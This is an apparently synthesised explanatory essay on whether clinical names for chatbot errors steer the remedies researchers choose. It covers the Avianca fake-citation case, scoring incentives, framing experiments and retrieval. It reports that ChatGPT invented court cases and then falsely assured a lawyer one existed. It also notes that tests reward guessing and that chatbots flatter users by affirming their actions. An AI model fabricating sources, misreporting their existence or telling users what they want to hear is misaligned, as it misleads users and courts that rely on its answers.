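# How clinical words such as hallucination, confabulation, delusion and psychosis shape the remedies sought for AI failures

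## Language models, clinical words and the argument that names steer remedies

Researchers, journalists and courts often describe the failures of AI chatbots in words borrowed from psychiatry and neurology. They say a chatbot "hallucinates" or "confabulates" when it confidently states something false, though a few writers prefer "delusion". "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin, worsen or take shape while a person is using chatbots heavily. Critics of this vocabulary argue that it does practical harm because a medical name suggests a cause, which then leads people to seek particular remedies. A remedy here is any intervention meant to prevent, detect or reduce a failure, whether it changes the model, the product, the care of the user or the law.

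### One failure under four names

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for such claims. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs the exchange from the saved prompts. The lawyer asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then typed "show me more cases", and the chatbot "complied by making them up". One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, looked like a federal appeals court ruling. It named three real judges, carried another case's docket number and quoted other decisions that do not exist either. When the lawyer later asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist"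 and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

Lawyers keep filing such citations. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, and the company Vaquill reports 2,184 by 10 October 2026. These totals include only what courts noticed, so they don't measure any model's error rate. Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney on 24 November 2026 over four invented cases and other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

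Calling *Varghese* a hallucination implies faulty perception, as if the program had lost contact with the world outside it. The obvious repair is then to restore that contact by giving it real court judgments to read.

Confabulation suggests that a speaker fills a gap in memory without noticing. If a model's errors are like this, the remedy is to test whether the model has the fact at all, or to have a person check its output for invented material. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, favour this word and expect a well-chosen metaphor to yield "plausible roadmaps for development".

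Delusion better describes the later exchange, in which ChatGPT confirmed that a case it had invented was real. The model remained wrongly confident when asked directly, so the natural remedy is to make its confidence match its accuracy. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that most discussions describe AI as hallucinating at people, but that people can also hallucinate with it, in a delusion spread across user and chatbot. If so, fixing the model would address only part of what went wrong in the Avianca case, because the lawyer looked for the full *Varghese* decision, could not find it, and still presented it to the court.

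The last name, "wrong guess", is the plainest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Their main remedy is to change how tests award points. A plain description is an account like this one, which explains the failure in terms of training, data, scoring or probability and uses no clinical or moral words. Understanding why anyone would find such an account sufficient requires knowing how models generate text.

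### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) outlines the process. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns which tokens tend to follow which sequences. To write, it ranks the candidates for the next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats. It does not always pick the top candidate, since some randomness makes the prose more varied. This procedure produces both real and invented citations, and no step in it checks them against a register of court decisions.

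Kalai and colleagues show that a model of this kind will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, where half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. They derive a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its confidence departs from how often it is right. For a person's birthday, there is one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. No pattern links a name to a date, so when a birthday is missing from the training text, the error rate on the judging task is close to a half, and twice that is nearly one. Under the paper's assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays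 in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can easily learn the format of a legal citation, but the volume and page number that go with a case name are much like birthdays and hard to learn.

Developers then turn this raw model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Post-training removes some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to developers tuning their models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and may score better. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave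 no credit for admitting ignorance.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or nine points when *t* = 0.9. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average from answering only if *p* is greater than *t*. The proposal assumes that developers will keep training models towards whatever the prominent tests reward.

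### The main kinds of remedy

Retrieval looks up documents for a question and gives them to the model to answer from. This reduces invention but doesn't end it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools built this way still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. According to Kalai and colleagues, one reason is that when the search finds nothing decisive, a model still does best under the usual scoring if it guesses.

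Fine-tuning is extra training on a chosen set of examples to change a model's behaviour. In one study that Kalai and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination rates at first but later raised them.

Abstention means that a model declines to answer or says it does not know. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a mechanism that enforces it. On fifty questions put to three older OpenAI models, the combination reduced hallucination to between 0% and 4%. The instruction alone had already reached 0% for two of the models, but those two also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered, and every abstention remedy has to balance fewer hallucinations against such refusals.

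Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs or trains. The effects of such interventions depend heavily on the model and the strength used. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), raising the strength of an intervention from 1 to 3 lowered the failure rate in all ten models tested, from 38% to about 15% in one Qwen model but only from 43% to 41% in one Gemma model. At a strength of 1,000, the failure rates of most of the models were back near where they had started.

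Other remedies leave the model unchanged. Product rules govern the software around it. A legal research service could block any citation that is not in its own database. Human checking makes users responsible for catching errors. Castel's order relies on this approach, since court rules already give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. One US state has also amended its rules to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist. But people often check poorly when they are busy or trusting. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that fake citations persist despite standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

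### The argument in premises

With the remedies laid out, the critics' case can take a definite shape:

1. A clinical word comes with an assumption about what causes the failure.
2. That assumption makes some remedies look natural and others beside the point.
3. Researchers then pursue the remedies that look natural.
4. So where the word is wrong, they spend effort on the wrong remedies.

The general idea is much older than chatbots. UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an entry in an encyclopedia of world problems, quotes Donald Schön, who argued in 1979 that metaphors underlie the stories people use to frame social problems and so "set the direction of problem solving". LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy, lists patterns of technological innovation among the things metaphors shape. Pantsar and Fabry cite a similar claim from cognitive science, that metaphors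 for attention define research programmes, including what counts as evidence.

Whether a clinical word implies a cause is mostly a conceptual question, which can be answered by looking up what clinicians mean by it. How AI researchers use the word is an empirical question, and they may use it without the clinical meaning or with no settled meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as a confident wrong answer. A word used this loosely may not imply the same cause in every paper. Loose use can also obscure what a method measures. When the same study re-evaluated fourteen methods for dealing with hallucination, most turned out to measure expressed uncertainty, which the study's definition excludes from hallucination.

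The step from cause to remedy is partly conceptual. If the problem is missing input, it makes sense to supply input. But which remedy looks natural to working engineers is an empirical question that framing experiments can test.

The claim that researchers act on the remedies a name suggests needs evidence from the history of the field. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites work reporting that phrases like "the model's reasoning" led even experts to overestimate AI systems and pursue questionable research directions. The argument needs this kind of claim, but "reasoning" has no clinical past, so applying the claim to "hallucination" would take further work.

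To conclude that a clinical word has wasted effort, one must also show that the remedy does worse than some alternative and that researchers would have done something different without the word. The second condition is hard to meet, as retrieval shows. Someone who thinks of hallucination as lost contact with reality will want to give the model documents. So will someone who thinks of the model as a program that continues text, because a true answer is a more likely continuation when the text in front of the model already contains it. The popularity of retrieval is therefore weak evidence of which idea led engineers to it.

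### Fit and influence

Whether a borrowed word fits an AI failure is therefore a separate question from whether it has influenced the remedy. A word *fits* when its defining clinical feature has a measurable counterpart in the AI case and the remedy it suggests works at least as well as one drawn from a plain description. A word has *influence* to the extent that evidence shows the word itself led researchers to a remedy.

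Philosophers usually apply a different standard from fit. Pantsar and Fabry ask whether "hallucination" helps people understand chatbots. They name three ways for a metaphor to fail: the two things may be too unlike, there may be no workable mapping between them, or the source of the metaphor may itself be too unclear to explain anything, as in "life is hell". They conclude that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Fit is harder to meet in one respect, because it requires a measurement and a remedy, but easier in another, because a word might mislead people about consciousness and still identify something they can measure and repair.

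A clinical word can fit an AI error badly or well without influencing the remedy. Kalai and colleagues put "hallucinate" in their title, remark at once that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", and then derive their remedy from scoring rules. The remedy may be good, but the poorly fitting word played no part in it. Smith and colleagues connect human checking with confabulation. Even if that word fits perfectly, it would have changed nothing, at least for lawyers, because federal courts already required them to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Castel applied that duty to ChatGPT's output while calling the cases "fake" and "bogus".

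Evidence that a clinical word influenced a remedy comes in three grades. The weakest is that the remedy came after the word. "Hallucination" was in wide use before most current remedies existed, so nearly all of them meet this test, including those the word did not influence. Testimony is better, meaning that a remedy's developers say the word led them to it. They are in a position to know, although people also tidy up the story of how they reached an idea, and a metaphor makes a good opening for a paper. The best evidence is a comparison showing that groups that used different words for the same failure chose different remedies. Even that can mislead. A psychiatrist's medical training may explain a preference for both the word "confabulation" and human oversight, in which case the psychiatrist would have chosen oversight without the word. Only an experiment that assigns the words at random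 removes this worry, but it has to study choices smaller than a research programme.

### Why sycophancy belongs with the clinical words

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a moral term for a fault of character, but AI researchers use it alongside the clinical ones. The critics' argument applies to it almost unchanged. "Sycophant" suggests a wish to please, and so suggests that the model's character needs repair, whereas a plain description would direct attention first to the ratings that rewarded agreement. The word is also a useful control, because if a moral word steers remedies just as a medical one does, the medical origin of the other words matters less than their critics suppose.

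There is also the practical reason that a chatbot's agreement can affect the person who receives it. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* cites a study in *Science* which found that chatbots of mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that this affirmation left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

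## Experiments on whether a name changes the remedy people choose

To test whether a name makes some remedies seem natural, researchers can describe the same problem to people under different names and ask what they would do about it. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote, in their own words, what Addison should do.

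The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and cage or kill it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading. The psychologists therefore predicted that, if readers reasoned the same way about the metaphors, beast readers would ask for police and prisons, and virus readers would ask for attention to root causes, schools and jobs.

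Enforcement was the main proposal of 74% of people who read that crime was a beast and 56% of those who read that it was a virus. Most people in both groups favoured it, but the beast version roughly doubled the odds of that answer. In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two reports differed by one word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus"), and 71% and 54% proposed enforcement. Many of these answers just asked for more police, who might be there to arrest people or to deter them. When the researchers reclassified such answers by what each person thought police were for, the gap widened, with 59% of the beast group and 37% of the virus group favouring enforcement.

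Three further experiments tested when the metaphor has this effect. In one, people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word. The two groups proposed enforcement equally often (64% and 65%), so having the word in mind was not enough. In another, people chose which of four issues they would investigate before advising the city, and 40% of the beast readers picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus readers. In the last, the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, and its effect disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows, including vague phrases such as "defense systems have weakened". A word like "hallucination" often appears in a paper's title, which is also an early position.

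When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of the students in the first experiment pointed to the metaphor. Most pointed to the statistics, which were the same in both versions. People's own accounts may therefore be a poor guide to whether a word influenced their choice of remedy. An engineer could sincerely but wrongly deny that the word "hallucination" influenced a design.

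### A failed replication and a reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the effect held when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated that version with better controls. They added a neutral report ("Crime is a problem") as a baseline for measuring the effect of each metaphor, and versions without the later phrases that could extend the metaphor. In two of their four experiments, people ranked the policies both before and after reading.

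The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so the team ran a fourth with 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of people who read that crime was a beast chose an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read that it was a virus and 56% of those who read that it was a problem. These differences could be due to chance, and the beast group had the lowest share even though the metaphor was expected to give it the highest.

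Reading about rising crime pushed people towards enforcement whatever the report called crime, but their prior opinions mattered more. People who had ranked an enforcement policy first before reading had about seven times the odds of doing so afterwards in the Dutch experiment, and about fourteen times in the American one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted, and reported two new experiments in which the metaphors still influenced people. They argued that such studies need up-to-date measures of what people think about each policy. This argument has some support, since Steen and colleagues concede that three of the five policies on the list leaned towards enforcement. But an effect that depends on choosing the right policies to list is not robust. The replication also leaves the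 2011 finding on free answers largely unchallenged, because it only tested choices from a list. A name might change which solutions people think of first but have little effect once they can see all the options.

### Names for an early cancer

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a breast condition in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Zehra Omer and colleagues asked 394 healthy women to imagine having it and to choose a treatment. The scenarios gave the same options and risks, and only the name changed, according to The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences*.

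| Name in the scenario | Surgery | Medication | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninvasive breast cancer | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Breast lesion | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Abnormal cells | 31% | 21% | 48% |

These women were more educated and more numerate than average, so general education does not seem to remove the effect. However, each woman chose a treatment after each of the three descriptions, according to Medical Xpress' *Terminology used to describe preinvasive breast cancer may affect patients' treatment preferences* (2013). She could therefore compare them, and may have taken the change of name as a hint to change her answer.

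A thyroid study suggests that this matters. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 550 Australian adults also saw three names in turn. Across all responses, 19.6% chose to have the whole thyroid removed when the condition was called "papillary thyroid cancer" and 10.5% when it was called "papillary lesion". When the analysis used only the first name each person saw and counted any surgery, the figures were 32.3% and 24.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. The second analysis counts different operations and has less data, so it does not show that the effect is absent, but it does suggest treating the breast figures as an upper estimate.

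In *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) showed each participant only one name for the diagnosis and varied how much people learned about the treatments. The participants, 1,340 men aged 50 or over and 1,435 women with male partners of that age, imagined a low-risk prostate diagnosis. Among women who read only a short description of the options, 27.4% preferred surgery or radiation when the diagnosis was called "cancer" and 15.8% when it was called "lesion". Among women who also saw the chances of side effects and of the disease spreading, the figures were 17.1% and 18.5%, so the name made no clear difference. When the diagnosis was called "cancer", adding this information reduced women's preference for surgery or radiation about as much as changing the name did. Among men, the name had a small and uncertain effect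 with either amount of information.

So a name seems to matter most to people who have little other information, and it may be reasonable for them to rely on it. A patient who hears "cancer" from a doctor can infer that the doctor considers the condition dangerous. Someone outside the field who reads that a chatbot "hallucinates" may likewise assume that experts chose the word because it describes the cause.

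### How a metaphor could suggest a remedy to engineers

Unlike patients, who choose from a list somebody else drew up, engineers have to come up with the options themselves. The usual account of how a metaphor might help them do so comes from Donald Schön, who called such a metaphor generative. *Generative metaphor* (Schön 1993, first published in 1979) uses the term for carrying a way of seeing from one area of experience into another, and so for how people set "the problems we later try to solve".

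His example comes from the 1960s, when he was working with product researchers on a paintbrush with synthetic bristles that left an uneven coat. Then somebody remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. McClintock, Ison and Armson (2004) write in *Conceptual Metaphors* that the researchers began to look at the spaces between the bristles, which they had been ignoring, and to think of them as channels for paint. On this view, a brush pumps paint onto a surface instead of wiping it on. Erard, a professional designer of metaphors, writes in his essay *See through words* that this led to new bristles that bent the right way.

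The metaphor worked by changing which part of the object the team examined. Thibodeau and Boroditsky measured something similar when they asked people which issue to investigate. If the same effect applies to chatbots, a team that thinks of a false answer as a hallucination would look first at what the model takes in, while a team that thinks of it as a bad guess would look first at how tests award points.

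But the story is one participant's recollection of a success, and nobody compared the team with one that lacked the pump analogy. It also differs from the AI case in two ways. The pump was a new comparison, made when the team was stuck, whereas most AI researchers inherit the word "hallucination" and may no longer think of perception when they use it. The team could also test its idea by building a brush and seeing whether the paint went on evenly. Schön held that seeing a thing differently does not mean understanding it better, and a team needs a test like this to tell whether it does.

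### Experiments on the words for AI errors

The obvious next experiment would show people the same chatbot error, vary whether it is called a hallucination, a confabulation, a fabrication or a mistake, and measure how much they trust the system, whom they blame and what they would fix. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have done this with either the public or AI researchers.

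Several experiments come close to testing whether a name changes the remedy people choose. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of 162 people, varied the kind of error a chatbot made and how it apologised. Loss of trust came up in about 18% of responses to a hallucination and 9% of responses to a factual error. But the errors themselves differed, so the gap isn't evidence about the effect of the word "hallucination". The University at Buffalo (2025) reported an experiment in which more than 300 working adults read about a workplace AI described either as "highly competent" or in neutral terms. The "highly competent" description made people more forgiving of minor errors but didn't improve trust after major ones. As with the prostate diagnosis, the description mattered less when people had stronger evidence.

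*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as companions, machines or tools. Participants who watched the companion video credited the models with more developed thought and emotion than other participants did. The machine and tool videos changed attitudes such as trust, but not beliefs about the models' mental capacities. This supports the idea that human terms affect what people believe about a model, but it does not show whether those beliefs change the remedy people would choose.

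Other studies give users information about errors that a change of name alone would not provide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several, including one by Cabrera and colleagues that described an AI's typical failures to some users and measured how many errors they caught.

Claims about blame are also untested. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that treating chatbots as agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them, and recommends "bullshit" over "hallucination". A fairly inexpensive randomised survey could test this. Testing the effect on remedies would require engineers as subjects, but it could follow the design of the 2011 crime study. Researchers could give engineers the same failure report under different names and ask whether they would first examine the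 training data, the documents supplied to the model, its confidence or the scoring of its tests.

### From lay readers to specialists

Until someone runs that study, the case for influence on AI researchers rests on experiments with people who read a paragraph or two about an unfamiliar problem and answered a few questions. There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in specialists. They already have opinions, and in the experiments by Steen and colleagues, prior opinion predicted people's choices far better than the metaphor did. They also know how the alternatives perform, and in the prostate study the word "lesion" had no clear effect when participants had that kind of information. Steen and colleagues also say that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the topic, and a person who has trained language models does not need the word "hallucination" to understand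 what the models do.

Evidence from professionals at work is scarce. The closest in Xanthos's review is a trial covering 238,886 adults who had spine scans. The trial added a note to the reports their clinicians received, saying how common such findings are. Spine-related care hardly changed, with an estimated fall of 0.7% and a margin of error that included zero. This evidence is only indirect, because the trial added information and did not rename the findings, but it suggests that wording which changes survey answers may not change practice.

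The main reason to think a name could still influence specialists is that they encounter it for years, far longer than an experiment lasts. In the crime study, people looked for information that matched the metaphor they had read, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that such choices could build on each other. In a research field, a name might similarly influence which data the first researchers collect and which tests they write. Later researchers would then compare remedies using those tests, and their results would seem to confirm the original choice. Expertise would offer less protection in that case, because the experts' evidence would depend on the name. No experiment has followed anyone long enough to observe this.

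A name seems most likely to affect specialists' choice of remedy soon after they adopt it, when they have few measurements and no settled list of remedies. It should matter much less once they can compare several remedies on tests that were not designed around the name. Early papers that use the clinical words are therefore better evidence of this effect than current usage.

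## Hallucination and the remedy of grounding answers in sources

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception-like experience with no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a review of the problem in text-writing software, quotes Blom's definition, in which a waking person has a percept "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world". A person who gives the wrong date for a battle has not hallucinated, because the mistake is not a sensory experience.

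*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes an instrument for users of language models, reports that clinicians use structured questionnaires to record which sense a hallucination involves, how intense and frequent it is, and how it affects the patient. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two main treatments for people who hear voices. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, can reduce the voices. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches reality testing, in which patients ask whether the experience makes sense and whether other people perceive it too.

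Reality testing resembles what AI developers call grounding, which means tying an answer to a source that supports it. AI researchers weren't describing a fault when they first adopted the word "hallucination", so the remedy probably didn't come from the clinic with the word.

### From sharper faces to unsupported summaries

An early use of the word "hallucination" is in the title of a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* by Mjolsness (1986). A better-known use is in *Hallucinating Faces* by Baker and Kanade (2000). Surveillance cameras often capture a face only a few pixels wide, and Baker and Kanade wrote a program that could enlarge such a picture eight times in each direction, from 12 × 16 pixels to 96 × 128. For each spot in the blurred picture, the program searched several hundred stored photographs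 of faces for the one that looked most similar there and took its fine detail. It then computed a sharp image that agreed as closely as possible with both this detail and the blurred original. Baker and Kanade described the extra pixels, which were the result they wanted, as "in effect, hallucinated".

The program beat a standard enlargement method by a wide margin on faces but did worse on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, because it added facial detail whatever the picture showed. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process adds no new information, although someone asked to recognise the face would be "much more confident" with the enlarged version. People now complain of much the same thing in chatbots, which add detail that isn't in the evidence and leave readers more confident. The face program counted as a success because its makers used it on one kind of image, where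 its guesses were usually good, and checked the results against the real photographs.

The word "hallucination" later came to be used as a criticism. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes how computer vision researchers began applying it to software that detected objects that weren't there. The paper also cites Koehn and Knowles (2017) on translation systems whose output was often fluent but unrelated to the source text.

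The output of a program that summarises articles should also match its input. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. For 500 BBC news articles, trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries written by four programs and by the original journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Some misused information from the article, such as one that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when he was still a candidate. Most added something from outside the article, and over 90% of these additions were wrong.

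The remaining additions were true, so a hallucination in this sense can be a correct statement. One program correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article didn't give the year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions like this. They also identified one cause in the training data, where journalists' one-sentence summaries often include facts that the rest of the article lacks. Programs trained on such examples are prone to add things too.

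By 2022, the standard definition of hallucination was text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. The survey justifies the clinical word on the grounds that a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception, just as hallucinated text is hard to spot at first glance. But in the clinical case the person hallucinating can't tell the difference, whereas an unfaithful summary is hard for its reader to detect and involves no false perception.

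Chatbots then began answering many questions without a source document, so their answers could be checked only against facts about the world. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". By that definition, a summary that faithfully repeats an outdated article may contain hallucinations, although it contains none as Maynez and colleagues define the term.

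### Three hundred definitions

Maleki and colleagues surveyed how different sciences define AI hallucination. They searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023, screened about 3,750 records and found 333 that defined the term in connection with language models. The definitions had no consistent core. Even among papers on translation, one described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the input. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, hardly anyone outside computer science had defined the term. The team narrowed some searches that returned too many results, so it will have missed some definitions, but adding them would hardly produce agreement.

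Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports that they found that definitions of hallucination had drifted, and that researchers' definitions differ from how the people affected experience the problem.

This disagreement makes it hard to judge remedies. If one team counts statements that a document doesn't support and another counts false statements, the same remedy can look excellent to the first and mediocre to the second. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, say that varied definitions make it harder to compare studies and assess whether remedies work.

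### Why the word seems to call for sources

If a hallucination is text that the input doesn't support, the remedy is to retrieve good sources for the model to use as input and make sure they support what it writes. A separate program can check this by testing whether a document entails a statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the document is. Maynez and colleagues found that scores from such tests agreed with human judgements of faithfulness better than the usual measures did, which compare a summary's words with those of a reference summary.

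The word "hallucination" may have had little to do with the practice of grounding answers in sources. Translation and summarisation begin with a source text, so researchers would have compared the output with the source even if they had called the errors "unfaithful" or "unsupported". Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" in a 2020 paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose title presents the problem as one of knowledge rather than perception. The title is weak evidence of their reasoning, but it doesn't support the idea that the clinical word led them to the remedy.

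Some evidence supports the critics. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* includes an audit of 91 papers from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in their titles. Fifteen per cent of them concluded that models need outside knowledge. Most of those (11% of the 91) had never tested whether rewording the question, giving another instruction or changing how the model picks its words would remove the error. These researchers went straight to supplying an input, as the critics would predict. But the audit has no comparison group of papers that call the same failures "errors" or "fabrications", so it can't show whether the word "hallucination" was responsible.

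The skipped test matters because many wrong answers disappear. The same study asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions without giving them any documents. When it reworded the questions without adding hints, or varied the instructions and settings, the models gave at least one correct answer to 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. The models already contained that information and may not have needed a document. For the questions that the models still got wrong under every variation, grounding was the best remedy available, but methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the errors they detected. Other kinds of method corrected almost none.

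Medical studies report better results. Heydari and Alavi found 21 relevant publications, only five of them empirical, and retrieval was among the remedies mentioned most often. In one of the five, a urology study, answers with retrieval were better than the basic model's in 88.5% of cases. A small Llama model with retrieval also outperformed one nearly nine times its size without retrieval, and the system declined to answer a question about an invented disease. The study used 150 questions in a single specialty, where developers can assemble a good set of documents.

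Two more of the five show problems that grounding can leave unsolved or make worse. One attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and documents alone don't fix reasoning. The other covered models that read medical images as well as text, and its improved retrieval system cut a measure of over-reliance on retrieved material from about 43% to 8%. The starting figure suggests that sources can also mislead a model that follows them when it shouldn't.

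### Speech transcription, where the word fits best

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording contains silence or unclear speech. De Boer and colleagues consider "hallucination" a better word for these errors than for a chatbot's false answers, which they would call confabulations. Whisper has a sensory input of a kind, and it can transcribe speech where there was no sound.

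They draw several parallels between Whisper's hallucinations and hearing voices, using figures from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. The study found that 38% of Whisper's hallucinations contained explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, and the voices that patients hear are often threatening or abusive. Whisper can repeat a word or phrase endlessly, and voices also repeat themselves. It sometimes produces another language when set to English, while bilingual patients may hear voices in either of their languages. Poor input raises the risk in both cases. Each decibel of hearing loss multiplies a person's odds of auditory hallucinations by about 1.02, so a loss of 30 decibels would raise the odds by roughly 80%.

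The link with poor input is the more useful of these parallels, because it indicates when errors will occur and what to change. The parallel in threatening content is less useful. In patients, the threatening content of voices may come from the way the brain processes threat, or from inner speech mistaken for someone else's. De Boer and colleagues attribute Whisper's violent phrases to patterns in its training data, so a developer who wanted to remove the phrases would learn more from the data than from psychiatry.

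Their article includes a table that sets treatments for patients beside remedies for machines. In outline:

| Failure | Treatment in people | Remedy in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (speech transcription) | Cognitive behavioural therapy, antipsychotic drugs, checking with other people | Calibrating confidence, lowering randomness, better signal processing |
| Confabulation (language models) | Feedback from others, questioning whether a memory is plausible | Retrieval, fact-checking, comparison with other models, better prompts |

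The table, compiled by specialists in hallucinations, lists retrieval under confabulation rather than hallucination. This suggests that "hallucination" doesn't naturally bring retrieval to mind, though the body of the article also compares retrieval with reality testing, a treatment for hallucinations. At the least, people who know the clinical meanings well can connect retrieval with either word.

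Some of the pairings are loose. De Boer and colleagues compare dopamine with temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks words. They explain that the two are alike only in function, since temperature is a single number, whereas dopamine acts on several kinds of receptor and has different effects in different parts of the brain. An antipsychotic dose therefore can't be converted into a temperature setting.

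Still, transcription comes close to meeting both conditions for fit. Silence is a direct counterpart to the missing stimulus, and anyone can measure its effect by playing the program a silent recording and counting the words it writes. The word also suggests a sensible remedy, cleaning up the sound or stopping the program from transcribing when there is no speech. A plain description leads to the same remedy. Whisper computes the most likely text for a given sound, so when the sound carries little information, the patterns it learned in training determine the output. De Boer and colleagues don't report a trial of one remedy against another, and since both descriptions lead to the same remedy, there may be nothing to compare.

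### Questions answered from memory, where it fits worst

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lead author Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model had no source document to contradict and no signal to misread.

A model answering from memory has no external source, even when it correctly gives Einstein's birthday. The absence of a source therefore can't be what separates its errors from its true answers. If a wrong date counts as a hallucination because the model produced it without any stimulus, a correct date given from memory would count as one too. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by frequency. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while an obscure person's may appear once or never.

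Retrieval often helps with such questions, even though the clinical account misdescribes their cause. The remedy it suggests can work whether or not the account is right. A person who has forgotten a birthday can also look it up, and nobody would call the forgetting a hallucination.

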